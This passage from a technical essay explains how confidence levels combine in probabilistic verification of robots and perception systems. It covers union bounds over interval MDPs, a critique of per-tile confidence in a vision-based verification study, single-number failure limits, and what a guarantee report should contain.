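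If the corridor model is built from ten intervals that each have 95% confidence, the claim that it contains the true system would be false in up to 40% of test programmes, so the model as a whole does not have 95% confidence. The crossing bound calculated from these intervals would still almost never be false, but somebody may use the same model for a property whose bound has less slack.

Giving each requirement its own 5% chance of error doesn't justify the claim "all our requirements hold at 95% confidence". Suppose the engineers use complete runs to bound the probability of crossing, of crossing within ten minutes and of crossing without touching a wall. If each bound has 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 85% confidence in all three together. The engineers can report three 95% claims, labelled as separate, or give each requirement a third of the 5% so that the overall confidence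 is 95%. If they calculate all three bounds from one interval MDP with an overall δ of 5%, they don't need to divide δ among the requirements.

### What adds to δ and what widens the set

A real system has sources of error besides its transition counts. If an error depends on random data, the verifier includes the probability of that error in the failure budget δ. If the verifier can prove a limit on an error, it enlarges the set of models to include everything within that limit, which lowers the certified value but uses none of δ.

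| Source of error | What the verifier does |
| --- | --- |
| Transition probabilities estimated from counts | Adds the chance that any interval misses |
| Graph learned from samples | Adds the chance of overlooking a transition |
| Camera errors estimated from test images | Adds the chance that any of their intervals misses |
| Continuous positions grouped into tiles | Widens the set to cover every position in a tile |
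| Numerical error in value iteration | Lowers the bound by the largest possible error |

Some errors both lower the guarantee and raise δ. Suppose the engineers tested the corridor robot on a level floor, and they can prove that the slope of the real floor lowers each crossing probability by at most 0.001. They subtract 0.001 from the lower end of every interval. The guarantee drops from 0.80 to 0.79, and δ stays at 5%. If the limit of 0.001 instead came from an experiment with 99% confidence, they would subtract the same amount and also raise δ to 6%.

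Counterfactual work by Lally and colleagues shows how large a deterministic widening can be. Several causal models can produce the same transition probabilities but differ on what would have happened under another action. Lally and colleagues take the worst case over all of these models, so their final model has the same confidence as the interval MDP they start from. In their grid-world task, the true expected reward was 333, but the average lower bound was only 249 even with the transition probabilities known exactly. Learning the probabilities from a million paths lowered the average bound by only 8 more.

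Assumptions fit neither type. The tests don't give a probability that the robot will never hit a bump that changes its later behaviour, and no finite widening covers every way the model's states could be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail.

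An assessor can still put a subjective probability on an assumption. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) does this for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. It assigns a probability to each claim in the argument and adds up the doubts, where the doubt in a claim is one minus its probability. Confidence in the top-level claim is then at least one minus the total doubt. If one claim has a probability of 95%, all the others must be certain for the argument to reach 95%. With twenty equally doubtful claims, each needs a probability of 99.75%. If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the calculation gives no guarantee.

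An engineer can use the union bound to add her doubt about the assumptions to δ. If she gives the assumptions a 2% probability of being false before testing, and the procedure has a δ of 5% when they are true, she should expect a false claim with probability at most 7%. This total is her degree of belief before seeing the data, and a colleague with different doubts would get a different one.

### An interval model for a camera

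*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds an interval MDP in which the uncertain part is perception. In one of its two case studies, a neural network estimates a car's position from an image, and a controller uses the estimate to drive the car up a hill. The controller and the car's dynamics are known, but the network's errors are not.

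The study divides the possible positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles and places the car in each tile to collect 100 position estimates. It sorts the estimation errors into 11 bins and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each bin. Each interval is allowed a failure probability of α/N, where α is the total allowed for the tile and N is the number of bins. By the union bound, all the intervals at one tile hold simultaneously with probability at least 1−α.

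The algorithm stops dividing there and gives every tile the whole α, but Peper and colleagues say that the model as a whole contains the true system with probability 1−α. Their other case study, a simulated agent that steers towards a waypoint, has 576 tiles. With α = 0.05, the failure probabilities add up to 28.8, so the union bound gives no guarantee about the whole model. The samples at different tiles are independent, so the verifier could multiply the confidence levels instead, but the result is 0.95⁵⁷⁶, or about 10⁻¹³. Clopper-Pearson intervals are conservative, so the real failure rate per tile is probably lower than 5%, but even at 1%, all 576 tiles would be right together only about 0.3% of the time.

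Their safety theorem doesn't close this gap. It states that if the model is sound with probability 1−α and has a worst-case safety probability of 1−β, then

P( the true system is safe with probability ≥ 1−β ) ≥ 1−α, over the training data.

The reasoning is standard for interval MDPs, but the theorem assumes that the whole model is sound, and the algorithm establishes soundness only for each tile individually. The per-tile confidence therefore doesn't match the final claim.

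Dividing α over the tiles as well would fix this. For the car, each tail of an interval would then have an error probability of about 2 in a million instead of 2 in a thousand. By a normal approximation, the intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide with the same 100 estimates per tile, or the engineers would need about 260 to keep the current width.

Two other steps need care. The first is computing the intervals, which the printed algorithm does only for bins that occur in the data. An error with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of not occurring in 100 estimates, and a model that treats it as impossible excludes the true system. A safe interval for an unseen bin would run from 0 to about 0.06. The second is the abstraction from continuous positions to tiles, which should be a deterministic widening. Peper and colleagues work out where the car can go next from the corners of each tile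 and error bin, but a neural-network controller may output an action at a point inside the box that it outputs at none of the corners. They report that the model covered every real trajectory they checked, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it covers all of them.

The certified values may well be true. For ten starting positions, the waypoint agent's guaranteed success probability ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, and in simulation it succeeded on every run in the four test sets from the original environment. But the work lacks a proof of the 95% confidence level. If the model were sound as a whole, a single α would cover all ten values.

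Peper and colleagues then switch to Bayesian statistics to ask whether the model still applies in a new environment. At each tile they start from a uniform prior over the error distribution, update it with new data, and compute the posterior probability that the distribution lies within the model's intervals. They take the median over the tiles as the confidence in the whole model. In environments like the training one, the median was 0.65 to 0.78, and in ten strongly shifted environments it was 0. The median is therefore a good indicator of large shifts. They left out smaller shifts, which they couldn't classify conclusively.

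The median isn't the probability that the whole model applies. It can be high even when the model is certainly wrong at the one tile next to a barrier. Peper and colleagues describe the minimum over tiles as a conservative alternative, but this is also too high. If ten tiles each have an independent posterior probability of 0.9, the minimum is 0.9, but the probability that all ten are right is 0.35. Their theorem for new environments also presents the posterior probability as a probability over the validation data, although a posterior treats the data as fixed and the model as uncertain. A correct version would give the posterior probability that all tiles conform, given the stated prior and the observed data.

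### One number for the data and the run together

A manager may want one figure instead of a value and a confidence level. It exists if we treat the tests and the next run as a single experiment. We draw the data D, compute the bound L(D), choose a policy, and run the system once. For given data, the run fails with probability 1−V. If the bound is correct, this is at most 1−L(D). If the bound is wrong, the run fails with probability at most 1, and this case has probability at most δ. Averaging over the data gives

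P(failure) ≤ δ + E[ 1−L(D) ].

The formula requires the next run to be independent of the tests, given the true system. The engineers can choose the policy from the data, provided that L is a valid bound for the chosen policy.

For the corridor, the table uses typical test results as a stand-in for the average.

| δ | Guaranteed crossing probability | Limit on the chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
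| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The customary δ of 5% isn't the best choice for this purpose. It is far too large for a very reliable system, because even a certified value of 0.9999 gives a limit of 0.0501. A limit near 0.0002 would require a δ of 0.0001, which under Hoeffding's inequality takes about 2.7 times as many samples as a δ of 0.05 for the same margin.

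The δ term is pessimistic because it treats every wrong bound as if failure were certain. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses a similar split into cases to get from confidence that a program has no faults to a probability of failure. If assessors are 99% sure that the program has no faults, and a faulty program would fail on at most one demand in 1,000, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most one in 100,000. The limit is this low because the assessors also know something about how often a faulty program would fail, whereas coverage alone gives no information about how likely failure is when a bound is wrong.

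The limit also contains the average of 1−L(D) over all the data sets the engineers might have seen, so it is not a statement about the one they actually saw. Replacing that average with the value from their own data is another form of the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. With the twenty-sided die, the average of 1−L is 0.95, and adding δ gives a limit of 1, which is true but uninformative. If the die shows 20, replacing the average with the value for the reported bound of 1 would give a failure chance of at most 5%, even for a robot that never moves. The data sets that give the best-looking results include the misleading ones, and only the average accounts for how rare those are.

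*Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) proposes a different single number, "assurance", which is the smaller of the reliability and the confidence. Three successes in three trials support a reliability of 68.2% at 68.2% confidence, so the assurance is 68.2%. This is a convenient way to pick one of the many reliability and confidence pairs that the same data support, but it isn't a limit on failure. A reliability of 0.75 has the same assurance at 75% confidence as at 99% confidence, while the two doubts (one minus the reliability and one minus the confidence) add up to 0.50 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

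### Scenario shares and credible levels

A scenario result contains three nested probabilities. Badings and colleagues give the example of a share of 80% at 90% confidence. If a drone must reach its target with probability at least 0.9, the method calculates a lower bound on the share of environments in which some policy meets that requirement, and this bound is correct in at least 90% of sampling exercises. In this example the bound is 80%. The result doesn't mean that the drone arrives on 80% of days, or that today's weather, once observed, has an 80% chance of being suitable.

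The single-number form gets one more term. The next flight can fail because the calculated share was too high, because the new day is one of the bad ones, or because the drone is unlucky on a good day. If 80% were the average result, the limit would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. For the policy that Schnitzer and colleagues certified on unknown drone environments, the corresponding terms are 0.01, 0.027 and 0.29, about 0.33 in total. Their 0.01 already covers both the choice of environments and the limited data from each, so adding the failure probability of the individual interval MDPs would count it twice.

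A Bayesian credible level does describe the data actually seen. If the posterior probability is 95% that the robot crosses with probability at least 0.80, then for someone who accepts the prior, the next run fails with probability at most

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24.

A credible level is calculated without averaging over other data sets, but it requires a prior. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that a credible interval needs this assumption in addition to those behind a confidence interval. Two people with different priors can correctly report different levels from the same tests. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider both uncertainty about dependability claims and the role of expert judgement in it inevitable, and they argue for treating that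 uncertainty formally. A report of a credible level should therefore name the prior, and it shouldn't describe the level as the success rate of the procedure.

### What to report

A reader can check a guarantee, and combine it with others, if the report contains these items:

- The property, the starting state and the certified value, including whether it is a lower or an upper bound.
- The total δ, and whether the probability is over test data, sampled environments or a posterior.
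- The policies and properties that the same δ covers jointly, and whether anyone chose among them using the data.
- The type of interval and the complete division of δ over successors, states, looks at the data and any learning of the graph.
- The number of samples, and the rule that decided when to stop.
- Every deterministic widening, with its size and the proof or experiment behind it.
- The assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as the choice of states, p_min, the prior, and the match between test conditions and use.
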